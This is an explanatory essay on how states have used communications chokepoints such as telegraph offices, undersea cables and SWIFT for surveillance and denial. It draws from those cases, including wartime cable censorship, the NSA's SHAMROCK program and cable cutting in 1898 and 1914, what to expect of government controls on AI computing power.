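# How States Have Used Communications Chokepoints, and What That Predicts for Controls on Computing Power

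## What a chokepoint is and why computing power is compared to one

A chokepoint is a point in a network or supply chain that most traffic or trade must pass and that few parties control. The word traditionally meant a narrow stretch of water, and *Chokepoints and the New Geography of Power* (Wood, 2026) begins with Hormuz, Suez, Panama and Malacca. Communications also have chokepoints, such as telegraph offices, undersea cables, internet providers and app stores, where governments have read, delayed and stopped messages, usually by giving an order to the company in charge. Since 2022 the United States has tried something similar with the specialised chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models, by restricting who may buy them. People in the field call the capacity of these chips "compute", short for computing power, and many of them regard it as a chokepoint in the same sense.

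The Strait of Hormuz is the clearest example of a chokepoint. About 20 percent of the world's oil and liquefied natural gas passes through it on any given day, and the tankers have no alternative route. Iran closed it in the opening days of the war that began in February 2026. *How to Fight an Economic War* (Fishman 2026) describes how drone and missile strikes on only a few ships changed the whole shipping industry's risk calculations, while tankers carrying Iranian oil kept sailing through.

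A chokepoint requires more than a large market share. Fishman, a scholar of economic warfare at the Council on Foreign Relations, adds two conditions: buyers must have no short-term substitute, and the country in control must be able to inflict much more pain than it suffers. Medical masks did not meet the first condition. In January 2020 the United States got roughly three-quarters of its masks from China, and American shelves emptied when Beijing curbed exports, but within a year American factories had quadrupled their output of N95 masks. A rare-earth mine, by contrast, typically takes nine years to reach production, so a country that controls rare-earth refining has a long time to use its position.

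### Farrell and Newman's theory

Most current discussion of chokepoints descends from *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019), which begins with the question of why so much of the world's traffic runs through a few places. The two political scientists argued that globalisation had concentrated power, contrary to the common view that trade and the internet spread it among many actors. They borrowed their explanation from the mathematics of networks.

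A network consists of nodes (banks, computers, ports) and the ties between them. In the simplest growth model, each newcomer links to an existing node with a probability proportional to the ties that node already has, so a bank with twenty connections attracts a new partner twice as often as a bank with ten. Small early leads compound, and a few nodes become hubs. Farrell and Newman add economic reasons why hubs form. A service is worth more to each user when others already use it, a central exchange costs less to run than many separate links, and firms at the center learn more, which draws others to them. Once a hub exists, anyone who wants to leave has to persuade many others to leave at the same time.

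SWIFT, the cooperative that carries payment instructions between banks, became a hub by accident. European and American banks founded it in 1973 to make transfers cheaper and safer, and partly because they feared having to depend on a rival system belonging to what is now Citibank. It grew from about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 to some 11,000 member institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016, when it carried over 6.5 billion messages a year.

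A state with power over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people could observe everyone else. It can also cut someone off, which they call the chokepoint effect. Since a chokepoint allows both, surveillance and denial are plainer names. To do either, the state needs legal or physical authority over the hub. It also needs domestic institutions that are able and willing to act, which means a regulator with the right powers, laws that permit the action, and no political resistance strong enough to stop it. Where several states share authority over the hubs, they have to cooperate. Britain had authority over such hubs before the First World War, when it dominated the world's submarine cables.

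Farrell and Newman test the idea on two cases. The United States and the European Union used SWIFT both for surveillance and to deny others access. The United States also conducted extensive surveillance on the internet, since much of the traffic ran through American companies. A former director of the National Security Agency said of this advantage, "This is a home game for us." Yet the United States did not cut other countries off from the internet. They argue this was because Washington had committed itself to leaving online business alone and lacked the institutions to direct companies.

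The internet case is weaker support than it looks, because Farrell and Newman also report that successive administrations believed an open internet served American interests. A government that does not want to cut anyone off will hold back whether or not its laws allow it. The SWIFT case raises a different difficulty, since it suggests that a credible threat against a company can largely substitute for formal authority over it. When the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, the EU resisted a new cut-off of Iranian banks, but SWIFT, which has its headquarters near Brussels, disconnected key Iranian institutions under threat of American sanctions. Farrell and Newman call their cases a plausibility probe, which seems right.

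The theory does not cover goods with many suppliers and no network behind them. Its example is the oil market, which has no single point of control. Hormuz is still a chokepoint because, although many countries sell oil, a fifth of the supply leaves by one channel. The theory also predicts that targets will respond by isolating themselves or building other networks. In 2018, for example, after Washington decided to exclude the Chinese telecoms firm ZTE from global supply chains, China's government began to reconsider its reliance on foreign chipmakers.

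### The AI chip supply chain

Many companies help produce an AI chip before anyone trains a model on it. A company such as Nvidia designs the chip, using software from a small group of vendors. A contract manufacturer, usually TSMC in Taiwan, prints the design onto silicon with extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, which use light to draw the finest circuit patterns. SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron supplies the fast memory that sits beside the processor, and TSMC usually packages the parts into one unit. The finished chips go into data centers, whose owners use them or, like cloud companies, rent them out over a network. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, puts one firm's share of AI accelerators at about 86 percent, Taiwan's share of leading-edge manufacture at 92 percent and TSMC's share of advanced packaging at about 90 percent.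 The research group Epoch AI calculates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of the compute they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

These shares measure different things. The 86 percent cannot be a share of all compute in use, because Google holds about a quarter of the world's compute and most of that runs on chips it designed. Akimitsu compares the steps using the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which competition authorities use to measure market concentration. The index is the sum of the squares of firms' market shares, multiplied by 10,000, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal firms score 2,500. Lithography scores 10,000, packaging 8,100 and high-bandwidth memory 4,174.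 Cloud infrastructure scores 1,410, below the 1,800 at which American agencies call a market highly concentrated.

Cloud rental is hardly a chokepoint by that index, which counts firms, but Farrell and Newman's theory depends on which state has authority over those firms. Fishman puts the combined share of four American cloud companies at over 70 percent, so Washington can give orders at this step even though no single company dominates it. Further up the chain, single firms do dominate, but they are Dutch or Taiwanese, so the United States needs either their governments' help or its own legal authority over the companies.

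Time matters for chips, as it did for masks. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) points out that replacing a chip may mean rewriting software and retraining engineers, even where a comparable chip exists. The strength of a chokepoint therefore depends on existing stocks and how long new capacity takes to build, as well as on market share.

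### Why compute looks governable

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) is the founding statement of the idea that governments could steer AI through its hardware. Its nineteen authors came from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes. The paper begins with the importance of compute. The amount used to train notable AI systems had grown 350 million-fold in thirteen years, and models had improved fairly predictably as it grew. The paper then argues that compute has a combination of four properties that the other ingredients of AI lack.

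Compute is detectable because training a leading model takes thousands of chips in one large installation. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts even before cooling. Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it, and a chip busy with one user's work is unavailable to another. A published algorithm or dataset, by contrast, can be copied for almost nothing. Compute is also quantifiable, since an inspector can count chips and look up how many operations per second each performs. Finally, its supply chain is concentrated, and a newcomer cannot quickly add capacity. Lithography like ASML's took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

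Sastry and colleagues rated the other inputs, and the trained model that comes out at the end, on the same properties:

| | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Concentrated supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

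The ratings are judgments, and the text qualifies several of them. An owner could hide a data center underground or inside another industrial site. Finding a data center does not reveal which models run there unless the operator monitors its customers and reports on them. Developers might also learn to spread training over many sites. Chips are also easier to detect in a large cluster than in a single crate, which draws no power and looks like other freight.

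Sastry and colleagues argue that the four properties could let governments see who is developing what, direct compute towards some projects and away from others, and enforce rules by withholding it. In Farrell and Newman's terms, the first use is surveillance and the third is denial. The comparison fits rented chips better than sold ones. A seller can refuse a sale, but after delivery the buyer can use the chip without the seller. A cloud company handles every job it hosts, much as a cable company handled every telegram it sent.

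*To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024), a shorter version of the paper by three of its lead authors, gives the warnings more space. It notes that better algorithms and hardware keep lowering the compute a given capability requires, and that some powerful specialised systems need little to begin with. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took less than a hundredth of the computation of GPT-4. It also warns that governments could use such controls against civil liberties or to entrench authoritarian regimes, and it recommends judicial review, public reports and regular revision of the thresholds.

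### Four questions, and a lopsided record

Whether governments misuse such powers is partly a historical question. Telegraph offices, app stores and cloud companies differ enough that comparing them requires asking the same set of questions about each.

- What was the control for at first, and what did the state use it for later? Use beyond the purpose that justified a control is mission creep.
- How did people get round it? They may evade it, by smuggling, rerouting or disguise, or they may substitute another source or technology, after which the control loses its force.
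- What did the intermediary do, meaning the company that runs the chokepoint and has to carry out the order?
- Who could overturn it? The answer bears on legitimacy: whether the control rests on public law, stays proportionate, allows review and has the acceptance of those it binds.

The demands made on SWIFT changed over time, and so did the company's response. In 1992 an international body that fights money laundering asked for its records, and SWIFT refused on the ground that it was only a carrier, like a telephone operator. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed the records to trace terrorist funds. SWIFT complied, since it could hardly resist when a copy of the records was in a Virginia data center. In 2012 the United States and the EU used the network to shut out Iranian banks over Iran's nuclear program. SWIFT's chief executive called the disconnection "extraordinary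 and unprecedented", but the company carried it out.

China built a substitute although it had not been the target. It watched the sanctions on Russia in 2014, and in 2015 it launched its own payment system, which Fishman says now has roughly 1,700 participating institutions. The governments that had banned Iranian banks lifted the ban as part of the nuclear agreement, at Iran's insistence. The surveillance program continued despite European objections, and senior American officials lobbied hard to keep it.

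The historical record is much better evidence of how controls widen than of how often they do, because some cases are more likely to be recorded than others. Controls that spread or failed noisily produced leaks, lawsuits and inquiries, while a control that did one limited job and then lapsed gave reporters little to report and litigants little to contest. Secrecy biases the record in the other direction. The public learned of the SWIFT program only when the *New York Times* reported it in June 2006, and some surveillance that outgrew its purpose has presumably never come out. Drezner observes in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* that networks existed for some time before anyone grasped how to use them for coercion, and studies seldom include the years in which a state held a hub and did nothing with it. Drezner also warns that commentators now call almost anything "weaponized",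 including Chinese dominance in medical supplies during the pandemic, where the fears proved exaggerated.

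## Reading and stopping telegrams

Telegrams were easy to control because telegraph staff had to handle every one. The sender gave a clerk the text on paper, an operator keyed it letter by letter, and another operator at the far end wrote it out. A government with its own officer in the telegraph office could read each message before it left, then pass, delay, shorten or stop it.

### Washington's censors, 1861-1862

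The Union government began censoring telegrams within months of the start of the American Civil War. In July 1861 General Winfield Scott announced that the Washington telegraph office would carry nothing about army operations without the commanding general's permission. He later said the order would not stop accounts of battles. But when Union troops fled from Bull Run two weeks after the order, the high command banned all telegraphed reports, correct or not, according to American Heritage's *The First News Blackout*. Secretary of War Simon Cameron meanwhile exempted the New York *Tribune*'s chief Washington correspondent, whose dispatches went out unread by censors.

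The House Judiciary Committee investigated the censorship and criticized the handling of one telegram. In December 1861 the government decided to release two Confederate envoys whom the navy had seized from a British ship, the *Trent*, and so avoided a war with Britain. At 2 p.m. on 27 December the censor was ordered to suppress all dispatches about the matter. Forty-five minutes later, the censor passed a telegram to New York from William Howard Russell, the correspondent of the London *Times*, that read "Act as though you heard some very good news, for yourself and me". The committee thought that anyone of ordinary judgment would have spotted the forbidden news, according to the extract in Civil War Notebook's *How Dr. Russell Got The Letter Of The Washington Telegraph Censor* (2012). The message was a stock market tip, sent while loyal newspapers were barred from telegraphing news of the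 decision.

The censors' instructions covered civil as well as military matters, and the censors often exceeded them, according to a newspaper summary of the committee's findings that Civil War Notebook reprints. The committee's report of 20 March 1862 included suppressed dispatches on politics and other subjects unrelated to army movements. It also noted that correspondents had stopped writing some commentaries because they knew they could not telegraph them. A count of stopped telegrams therefore understates the effect of censorship, because it omits the commentaries that were never written.

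By then the War Department had taken charge. In January 1862 the U.S. Congress had authorised the president to take over telegraph lines, and in February Lincoln did so nationwide under the War Department's *Executive Order—Taking into Military Possession all Telegraph Lines in the United States*. The department announced that it had replaced the old censorship with a "military supervision" that left political and private messages alone. In April the House resolved that the government should not interfere with telegrams unless they would help the enemy or reveal military operations, according to another newspaper report in Civil War Notebook.

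The resolution was a non-binding opinion, and that summer officials suppressed much of the reporting on General McClellan's defeat near Richmond. Senator Henry Wilson, a founder of the governing Republican party, denounced "an organized system of lying". Reporters for the New York *Herald* evaded the censors by smuggling dispatches to colleagues in Baltimore, who sent them on to New York by messenger.

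### How Britain came to carry the world's messages

The US government could intercept only telegrams that crossed American lines. By 1900, Britain could also intercept other countries' telegrams, because many of those countries could send messages overseas only through British cables.

Britain dominated undersea cables partly for technical reasons. An undersea cable needs a coating that keeps out water, and the usual one was gutta-percha, a tree latex from Southeast Asia that softens when heated and lasts well in seawater. Siemens Brothers patented an early coating technique in Prussia, but *Ireland, Telecommunications and International Politics 1866-1922* (de Cogan, 1993) traces the foundations of British dominance to an alternative method by Henry Bewley of Dublin. Britain also had the most trade and the largest empire, which gave it the strongest motive and the best means to build a global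 network, according to Not Even Past's *To Rule the Waves*. By the First World War, British companies controlled cable production, the only competent cable-laying fleet and the repair facilities, according to *Strategic Studies Quarterly*'s review of *Nexus*, Jonathan Winkler's 2008 history of wartime communications.

The British state paid for little of this. The Treasury subsidised early attempts to reach India and Canada but stopped when they failed. Private investors financed the expansion of the 1870s, partly with money the government had paid out to nationalise the inland telegraph. German scholars of the 1890s nevertheless counted cables by nationality and treated the companies in London as arms of the British government. Tworek (2016), in *How Not to Build a World Wireless Network*, calls this a misreading, because most cables belonged to private multinational companies, many of them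 Anglo-American. The government controlled landing rights (permission to bring a cable ashore) but not the cables themselves.

Control of landing rights was enough in practice to give Britain power over messages carried by foreign-owned companies. The American-owned Commercial Cable Company opened a station at Waterville in Ireland in 1885, with its own line to France that avoided Britain. In 1911 Western Union, also American, took over the neighbouring stations at Valentia and Ballinskelligs. De Cogan shows that both companies valued their licences to land cables on British territory and accepted whatever conditions the government attached.

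The government also wanted its own cable route. After a scare over Russian expansion in 1885, the Colonial Defence Committee recommended an "All Red Route" for official traffic, named after the colour of the empire on British maps. Its cables would land only on territory belonging to the empire or its trusted friends, trusted staff would run it, and messages would be censored in a crisis. A cable under the Pacific completed the circuit in 1902.

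France and Germany relied on British cables to reach their new African colonies, and on several occasions British officials inspected and delayed their messages for diplomatic advantage. They did this during the Fashoda incident of 1898, a military confrontation with France on the upper Nile. During the Boer War (1899-1902) Britain censored news from South Africa, which alarmed the French and Germans and pushed Germany towards wireless telegraphy. According to Fairclough (2020), in *The Ethical Challenge of Information Warfare*, the scheme that the Committee of Imperial Defence drew up in 1911 for a war with Germany grew out of what British planners learned in the Boer War.

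### Inside the cable censorship, 1914-1918

In December 1913 the War Office issued rules for censoring cables throughout the empire. The censors were to deny military information to the enemy, stop false reports that might lower civilian morale, and collect news of the enemy for government departments. They were also to prevent any person or firm, even a neutral one, from using British cables to trade with the enemy, while interfering as little as possible with legitimate commerce. Economic warfare was therefore part of the plan eight months before the war began. The purpose of censorship had widened, as a matter of deliberate policy, since the 1885 committee, which had worried about keeping official messages safe.

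Censors first had to make messages readable. On 4 August 1914, the day Britain declared war, New Zealand's telegraph department announced that cables must be in plain English or French, except for coded British government messages, according to the *Press* of Christchurch, in *Censorship of Cable Messages* (1914). A Sydney report of the same date, *Strict Censorship*, adds that every message had to carry the sender's full signature. Many firms had registered short telegraphic addresses to use instead of their full names. In October the colonial government in Hong Kong again allowed these on some routes, according to the Hongkong Government Gazette's *Cable Censorship* (1914), but only for the recipient and not as a signature, so the censor still knew who had sent the message.

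The ban on codes badly hurt businesses. Banks and even small companies had used private codes to shorten their telegrams and hide them from competitors, and commercial traffic fell dramatically. The authorities later permitted certain codebooks and put decoding clerks in the censors' offices. Firms could again send short messages that their rivals couldn't read, but the British government could still read them.

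The next step was to make sure that nothing bypassed the censor. The Post Office censored telegrams at the Central Telegraph Office in London until army officers could take over, and it kept watch at the coastal cable stations. In Ireland the censors at first worked at the cable stations. In October 1914 those at Valentia and Ballinskelligs moved to Western Union's London offices, and Post Office staff at the stations checked that each message had gone through London before it was sent. One censor stayed at Waterville, where traffic between France and America would otherwise have escaped censorship.

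Most of these censors were retired army officers who knew little about cables, and messages often waited two weeks or more. On 8 August 1914 the MP T. P. O'Connor asked for more staff to handle cables to the United States (Hansard, 1914). Western Union complained through the U.S. government, and Britain's foreign secretary, Edward Grey, replied on 23 August (U.S. State Department, 1914). In a later statement, also in the State Department's files, the British government put the traffic at about 50,000 commercial telegrams a day and said censors had delayed or stopped only a small number, because they suspected hidden codes.

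The same statement contained a limited right of appeal. If the American ambassador gave the date of a telegram and the addresses of its sender and recipient, the censor would say whether it had been stopped and why. The sender therefore had to notice that a message was missing and persuade a diplomat to ask.

Few staff monitored the stations relative to that traffic. By the end of the war the Post Office had 20 technical staff watching the three Irish stations, while Valentia alone employed 200 people. The Press Bureau, which handled news rather than commercial telegrams, employed about fifty censors and stayed open day and night, according to StudyLight, an online collection of encyclopaedias.

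These checks did not stop a determined insider. Days before the Easter Rising of 1916 in Dublin, Eugene Ring, an operator at Valentia, sent a colleague in Newfoundland an irregular message asking whether he wanted to buy a bicycle. The Post Office checker caught it, and the Ring family probably realized from this that they could not use the cable directly. Eugene's brother Tim then went to the local post office and, under a false name, sent an ordinary telegram to a New York address saying that Tom had had a successful operation that day. The censors in London passed it, and news of the Rising reached America before the government could suppress it.

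The army then demanded that Western Union replace every operator with republican sympathies. The company agreed on condition that the Post Office or the army supply replacements. Neither had enough skilled operators, so even in wartime the government depended on the company's staff to keep the chokepoint working. Western Union dismissed Eugene, who had broken company rules. Tim had broken none, and after his release from prison in 1917 he got a job in the company's accounts department in London.

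### The blockade and the American complaint

Cable censorship became part of the naval blockade of Germany. Neutral merchants who bought goods for German customers usually arranged credit, shipping and payment by cable, so a censor who read their messages could expose a deal or delay it. According to Fairclough, control of the cables and the cutting of Germany's own restricted German access to foreign banks and to supplies from outside Europe.

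The censors also read diplomatic telegrams. In January 1917 the German foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, offered Mexico an alliance against the United States in a telegram sent through American diplomatic channels. British officials intercepted and deciphered it as it passed through Britain, then gave a copy to the American ambassador. Its publication in March helped bring the United States into the war, although Fairclough gives more weight to the sinking of American merchant ships.

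Neutral Americans also complained that British officials were using intercepted telegrams to help British firms win trade from them. This suspicion was part of the wider Anglo-American competition over communications that Winkler describes. Britain certainly had the opportunity. Its censors read thousands of American commercial messages, the ban on codes left those messages unprotected, and under the 1913 rules, censors were to pass what they learned about the enemy to government departments. Censorship also delayed American telegrams, which could help British competitors even if they never saw the messages.

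The complaint that Britain deliberately spied for commercial gain is plausible, but the evidence for it is much weaker. Proof would require something like an American firm's intercepted telegram in the files of a British rival, or a lost contract that someone could trace to a leak. The record shows that Britain could have spied this way, and that Americans who wanted their own cables and radio stations had reason to believe it did. The rules required censors to spare legitimate neutral trade, but censors may not have obeyed them.

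British censors stopped holding up messages after the war, but the government went on collecting them. Landing licences required the cable companies to give the Post Office copies of each day's traffic. The practice continued after it was questioned at a US congressional hearing, and lasted until the 1960s, when the journalist Chapman Pincher exposed it. Copying telegrams is easier to hide than censoring them because the telegrams still arrive.

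### SHAMROCK, 1945-1975

The United States had a similar arrangement for thirty years, without even a licence condition to support it. During the Second World War, censorship laws gave military censors access to all international telegrams, and military intelligence received copies of relevant foreign traffic. The Army wanted to keep this source after the war, so on 18 August 1945 it sent two representatives to New York to ask the main telegraph companies for foreign governments' telegrams.

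A Senate committee under Frank Church investigated the intelligence agencies in 1975 and 1976 and later reconstructed what followed. According to its report, *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans*, an official at ITT "very definitely and finally refused". Western Union agreed unless the attorney general ruled the plan illegal. The Army's men then went back to ITT and suggested that it would not want to be the only company holding out. ITT agreed the same day, on the same condition as Western Union. The president of RCA also made final approval depend on the attorney general.

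The companies had good reason to hesitate. The Communications Act of 1934 barred telegraph staff from disclosing the contents of messages, and the companies' lawyers all advised against taking part. Executives also feared that the communications workers' union would find out and report them. The documents do not show that the attorney general, Tom Clark, gave the opinion the companies had asked for. Even so, ITT and Western Union had joined by 1 September, and RCA by 9 October.

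The companies kept asking for legal protection. In December 1947 Defense Secretary James Forrestal assured ITT and RCA on President Truman's behalf that they would not be prosecuted, but warned that the assurance could not bind future officials. In 1948 his office quietly sought an amendment that would have made the arrangement lawful. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it, though not unanimously, and the Defense Department let it drop rather than have the Senate debate it publicly. The companies obtained one more assurance in 1949 and apparently never asked again. The National Security Agency (NSA), which Truman created in 1952, inherited the program, code-named SHAMROCK.

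Each company supplied its messages in its own way:

| Company | What it supplied | How |
|---|---|---|
| RCA Global | Virtually all its international traffic | Paper tape, which government staff sorted by hand on the company's premises; magnetic tape from 1963 |
| ITT World Communications | Virtually all its international traffic | Microfilm and paper tape; magnetic tape from about 1965 |
| Western Union International | Mainly the traffic to one foreign country, until 1972 | Company staff filmed the messages, and a courier collected the film at about four in the morning |

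In the early years, the volume of paper gave Americans some protection. NSA received miles of punched tape, and several witnesses told the committee that sorting it by content would have been close to impossible. From 1964, NSA could run RCA's traffic, now on magnetic tape, through a computer and select messages that matched a list of names. It was already compiling "watch lists" of Americans, at first to follow travel to Cuba and threats to the president. In 1967 it added people active in the antiwar and civil rights movements, and by 1973 the lists included about 600 American citizens. SHAMROCK had begun as a search for the enciphered telegrams of foreign governments, but NSA could now use the same tapes to find Americans' messages without asking the companies for anything new. In the program's last two or three years, NSA analysts reviewed about 150,000 telegrams a month.

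A courier took the reels by train from New York to NSA's headquarters in Maryland every day. From 1966 the CIA rented an office in Manhattan, under the guise of a television tape company, where NSA could copy them. The arrangement ended in 1973 after the CIA's lawyers became uneasy. One lower-level NSA manager ran the program from 1952 to 1970. That manager reported to the deputy director, Louis Tordella, who recalled years in which he heard nothing about it.

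None of the companies asked what NSA did with the telegrams. Executives who inherited the arrangement assumed that someone had properly approved it. In the 1960s, a Western Union executive found NSA's microfilm machine on the transmission floor and asked whose it was. The executive recalled that NSA removed the machine after being told to put its request in writing. NSA's records show no removal, and NSA kept receiving the company's telegrams until 1972, when company officials again discovered the arrangement and stopped it. The companies were not paid, and both they and NSA described the motive as patriotism.

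The Church Committee exposed SHAMROCK, but it was James Schlesinger, the defense secretary, who ended it, on 15 May 1975. NSA told the committee that the program had stopped producing much of value and that the risk of exposure had grown. Britt Snider, the committee's investigator, recalls in *Recollections from the Church Committee's Investigation of NSA* (1999) that he asked an NSA official whether the inquiry had prompted the decision and was told "Not really". That answer is hard to reconcile with what NSA told the committee about exposure.

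Snider had found the lead by luck in a CIA file of past abuses, which mentioned an office in New York for copying telegrams. President Ford telephoned committee members to try to stop publication, and the attorney general appealed to them in person. The committee voted to publish anyway, largely along party lines, and Church read the report into the record on 6 November 1975. Snider had advised against naming the companies, arguing that they had acted out of patriotism. The committee's chief counsel replied that they had owed their customers privacy. A House subcommittee later berated the companies' executives, and customers sued.

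The committee published its main findings from an incomplete record. NSA had assured the committee that it had examined all its documents on SHAMROCK, but in March 1976 an employee produced a file with the Army's account of the 1945 meetings. A month later, nine more papers turned up at the National Archives. These documents revealed the lawyers' warnings and the failed amendment of 1948.

Snider came to believe the scandal had done some good. Companies and agencies began putting their agreements in writing, and NSA adopted strict rules on Americans' communications. He wrote this in 1999 as the CIA's inspector general, two years before the September 11 attacks led the US Treasury to subpoena SWIFT's records.

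## Cutting cables and refusing them a landing

Censors could read only messages that passed through their offices, and some cables bypassed those offices. A government could cut such cables in wartime or refuse to let them come ashore in peacetime.

### How a crew cut a cable, and how another repaired it

Finding the cable was the hard part. Charts showed roughly where it lay, but before satellite navigation a ship out of sight of land could not fix its position precisely. The crew lowered a grapnel, a hooked anchor on a rope, and towed it slowly across the line of the cable until the strain on the rope rose. They winched up whatever they had caught and, if it was the cable, sawed through it.

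During the First World War, German engineers adapted the method for submarines. According to the Naval Submarine League's *German Special Submarine Operations During WW I*, the boat crept 10 to 20 feet above the seabed while an engineer watched a gauge measuring the strain on the grapnel's rope. A shearing device on the grapnel cut what it caught. The crew often couldn't tell whether they had severed the cable, damaged it or only moved it. On a training run, one boat accidentally cut a cable belonging to Germany's ally Austria-Hungary.

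Repair crews also used grapnels to bring up the broken ends, then spliced in a new length. A cut therefore lasted only if the attacker could keep repair ships away. From 1915 Germany repeatedly cut British cables under the North Sea, but Britain controlled enough of that sea to mend them, according to the naval historian Andrew Boyd in *The security of subsea cables*. When Germany severed Russia's links with its allies through the Baltic and the Black Sea, Britain laid new cables around northern Norway. Britain had so many spare routes that an enemy would have had to cut 49 cables to isolate it, compared with 15 for Canada and 5 for South Africa, according to Oxford's Museum of the History of Science.

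### The American cuts of 1898

The United States cut cables widely in its war with Spain. On 1 May 1898 Commodore George Dewey defeated the Spanish squadron in Manila Bay. He proposed through the British consul that both sides use the cable to Hong Kong, which was owned by the British firm Eastern Extension. The Spanish authorities refused, and the next morning Dewey had the cable cut. Both sides lost their fast link home, but Dewey could still send dispatches by ship to Hong Kong, about 600 nautical miles away.

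Although Hong Kong was British territory, Eastern Extension then obeyed a Spanish order to seal the Hong Kong end of the line so that the Americans could not use it. The company refused an American request to reopen the line. The British government asked Madrid to reopen it for the sake of shipping, but Spain would agree only on terms the United States could not accept.

Spain depended on foreign cable companies to communicate with Cuba and Puerto Rico. The Americans could shut down Havana's cable to Key West from the Florida end without cutting it, but on Cuba's south coast they had to fight to cut the cables. Winkler's *Silencing the Enemy*, in War on the Rocks, describes the raid at Cienfuegos on 11 May. It took 30 men to lift the first cable into their boats and more than half an hour to hacksaw through it. They cut a second in view of arriving Spanish troops and abandoned a third, less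 important one under heavy rifle fire. Participants in the raid received 51 of the 112 Medals of Honor awarded in the war.

Elsewhere the technique failed. Crews from two other American ships dragged fourteen times for the cables between Santiago and Cienfuegos and brought up only the grapnel, with its prongs bent straight.

### Why the owners got no compensation

In peacetime the law protected cables. The *Convention for the Protection of Submarine Cables*, signed in Paris in 1884 and in force from May 1888, made it an offence to break a cable outside territorial waters "wilfully or by culpable negligence" (English text in the Irish Statute Book's *Submarine Telegraph Act, 1885*). Its last provisions did not limit the freedom of action of states at war, as the Belgian foreign minister explained in a paper for the Belgian Chamber of Representatives. Dewey had in any case cut the Manila cables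 in Spanish waters, where the convention did not apply.

Eastern Extension wanted the United States to pay for the repairs, which had cost £912 5s. 6d. The British government took up the claim, and an arbitration tribunal ruled on it on 9 November 1923. The award, printed in Reports of International Arbitral Awards as *Eastern Extension, Australasia and China Telegraph Company, Ltd* (1923), records that Britain accepted the cut as a "proper military measure" and agreed that in 1898 no treaty or rule required compensation. Britain asked for the money on grounds of fairness, and because the United States had paid a French company for similar damage. Winkler attributes Britain's concession to its wish to have the same right in its own wars; by 1923 it had already used that right against Germany.

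The tribunal rejected the claim for two reasons. The first was that a state at war may stop its enemy from communicating across the high seas. The arbitrators reasoned that if it may stop ships carrying the enemy's dispatches, it may also cut the cables that carry them.

The second reason was that Eastern Extension had not acted as a neutral. Under its concession from Spain, it had accepted Spanish supervision and placed its stations in government offices in return for a partial monopoly and tax exemptions. It had also obeyed the order to seal the Hong Kong end. The tribunal concluded that the company was in effect a Spanish public service and had knowingly taken the risk. The French company had repaired its cables at the Americans' request and carried messages between the navy and President McKinley. The tribunal saw nothing wrong in paying the French company and refusing to pay Eastern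 Extension.

An intermediary could therefore lose its protection by obeying the state whose territory it worked in. A neutral company without a Spanish concession would probably have lost too, because the tribunal's first reason covers any cable an enemy uses. The same tribunal rejected a second British firm's claim on practically the same grounds in the *Case of the Cuba Submarine Telegraph Company, Limited (Claim No.27)* (2017).

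### August 1914

In 1912 Britain's Committee of Imperial Defence approved plans to cut all of Germany's main international cables if war came. The Post Office, which had its own cable ships, would do the work under the Admiralty's direction.

On 5 August 1914, the day after Britain declared war, the Post Office ship *Alert* left Dover, raised five German cables in the English Channel and cut them. The cables had linked Germany with France, Spain, Tenerife and, through the Azores, New York. Many accounts wrongly name the ship as the *Telconia*, an error that came from a retired naval officer's recollection decades later. They include Barbara Tuchman's popular book *The Zimmermann Telegram* and Westwood's *Electronic Warfare and Signals Intelligence at the Outset of World War I*, which relies on a 1962 history of British counter-espionage. Later scholars, including Ashdown in *CS Alert* (2021),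 credit the *Alert*.

Westwood adds that a cable ship returned a few days later and pulled up several thousand feet of the severed cables so that Germany could not repair them. British ships also shelled the German station on the Pacific island of Yap and cut another cable near the Azores in November. A line from West Africa to Brazil lasted until September 1915, when a British cable ship cut it near Monrovia.

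Germany cut cables too, but for most of the war it spared the Allied lines across the Atlantic because it judged that cutting them would hurt it as much as its enemies. It reversed this policy after the United States entered the war, and in May 1918 a German submarine cut two cables off New York. Germany's attacks were too scattered to isolate any country.

### How cutting helped Britain listen

Losing its own cables left Germany with two main ways to reach the outside world, both of which Britain could monitor. It could send messages by radio from a powerful station at Nauen, near Berlin, whose signals the British could pick up. Or it could ask neutral countries to carry messages on cables that crossed British-controlled territory, but Boyd notes that Britain could demand copies of that traffic.

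Historians disagree about whether Britain cut Germany's cables to intercept its messages. According to the Naval Submarine League, the planners wanted to push German traffic onto British cables or into the air, where they could intercept it. Boyd describes the aim as isolating Germany. Westwood leaves open whether the planners foresaw how much intelligence they would gain. Britain needed codebreakers to make use of the intercepted messages. The Admiralty's codebreaking office, Room 40, had about 50, and code books recovered from German ships and airships helped them greatly. By a post-war estimate, they decoded some 15,000 German messages.

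The most famous intercepted message was the Zimmermann telegram to Mexico. President Wilson had let German diplomats use the American diplomatic cable because he hoped to negotiate peace, so the message went from the American embassy in Berlin through Copenhagen and London to Washington. Publishing the intercepted copy would have revealed that Britain was reading American diplomatic traffic. But the German embassy in Washington had sent the message on to Mexico City by commercial telegraph, and a British agent obtained a copy there that Britain could present as its source. Zimmermann then admitted that the telegram was genuine.

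The *Alert*'s cuts did not make this interception inevitable. Germany would probably have lost its own line to New York by 1917 anyway, because the line ran through the Azores, which belonged to Portugal, and Portugal joined the Allies in 1916. But the cuts forced Germany onto routes where Britain could read its messages from the first days of the war, and gave Britain more than two years of practice at reading them.

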